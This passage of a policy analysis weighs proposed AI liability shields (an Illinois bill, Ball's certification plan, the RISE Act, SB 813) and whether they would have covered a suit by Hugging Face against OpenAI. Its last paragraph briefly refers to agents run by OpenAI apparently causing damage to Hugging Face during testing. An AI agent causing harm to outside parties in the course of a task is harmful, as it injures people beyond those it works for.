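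This argument works only if the shield gets developers to do something they otherwise wouldn't. California already requires large developers to publish frameworks and model reports, so the Illinois bill would have rewarded them mostly for documents they had to write anyway. Ball's certification would add more, because a developer would have to meet someone else's standards. But a legislature could also require certification without changing liability, as Illinois did with audits. The case for a shield is strongest where politicians can't pass a mandate and developers wouldn't accept certification without a reward.

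The shields would also conflict with the Trump administration's wish to rely on existing liability law. If states removed that liability for the largest harms and Congress added no federal duties, developers would face neither rules nor lawsuits over those harms.

None of the four would clearly have protected OpenAI from a suit by Hugging Face. Ball's plan covers misuse by customers, but OpenAI was running the agents itself. The RISE Act covers professional use. The reported damage was far below the Illinois threshold. SB 813 might have mattered if a private body had certified the model, but OpenAI was still testing it.
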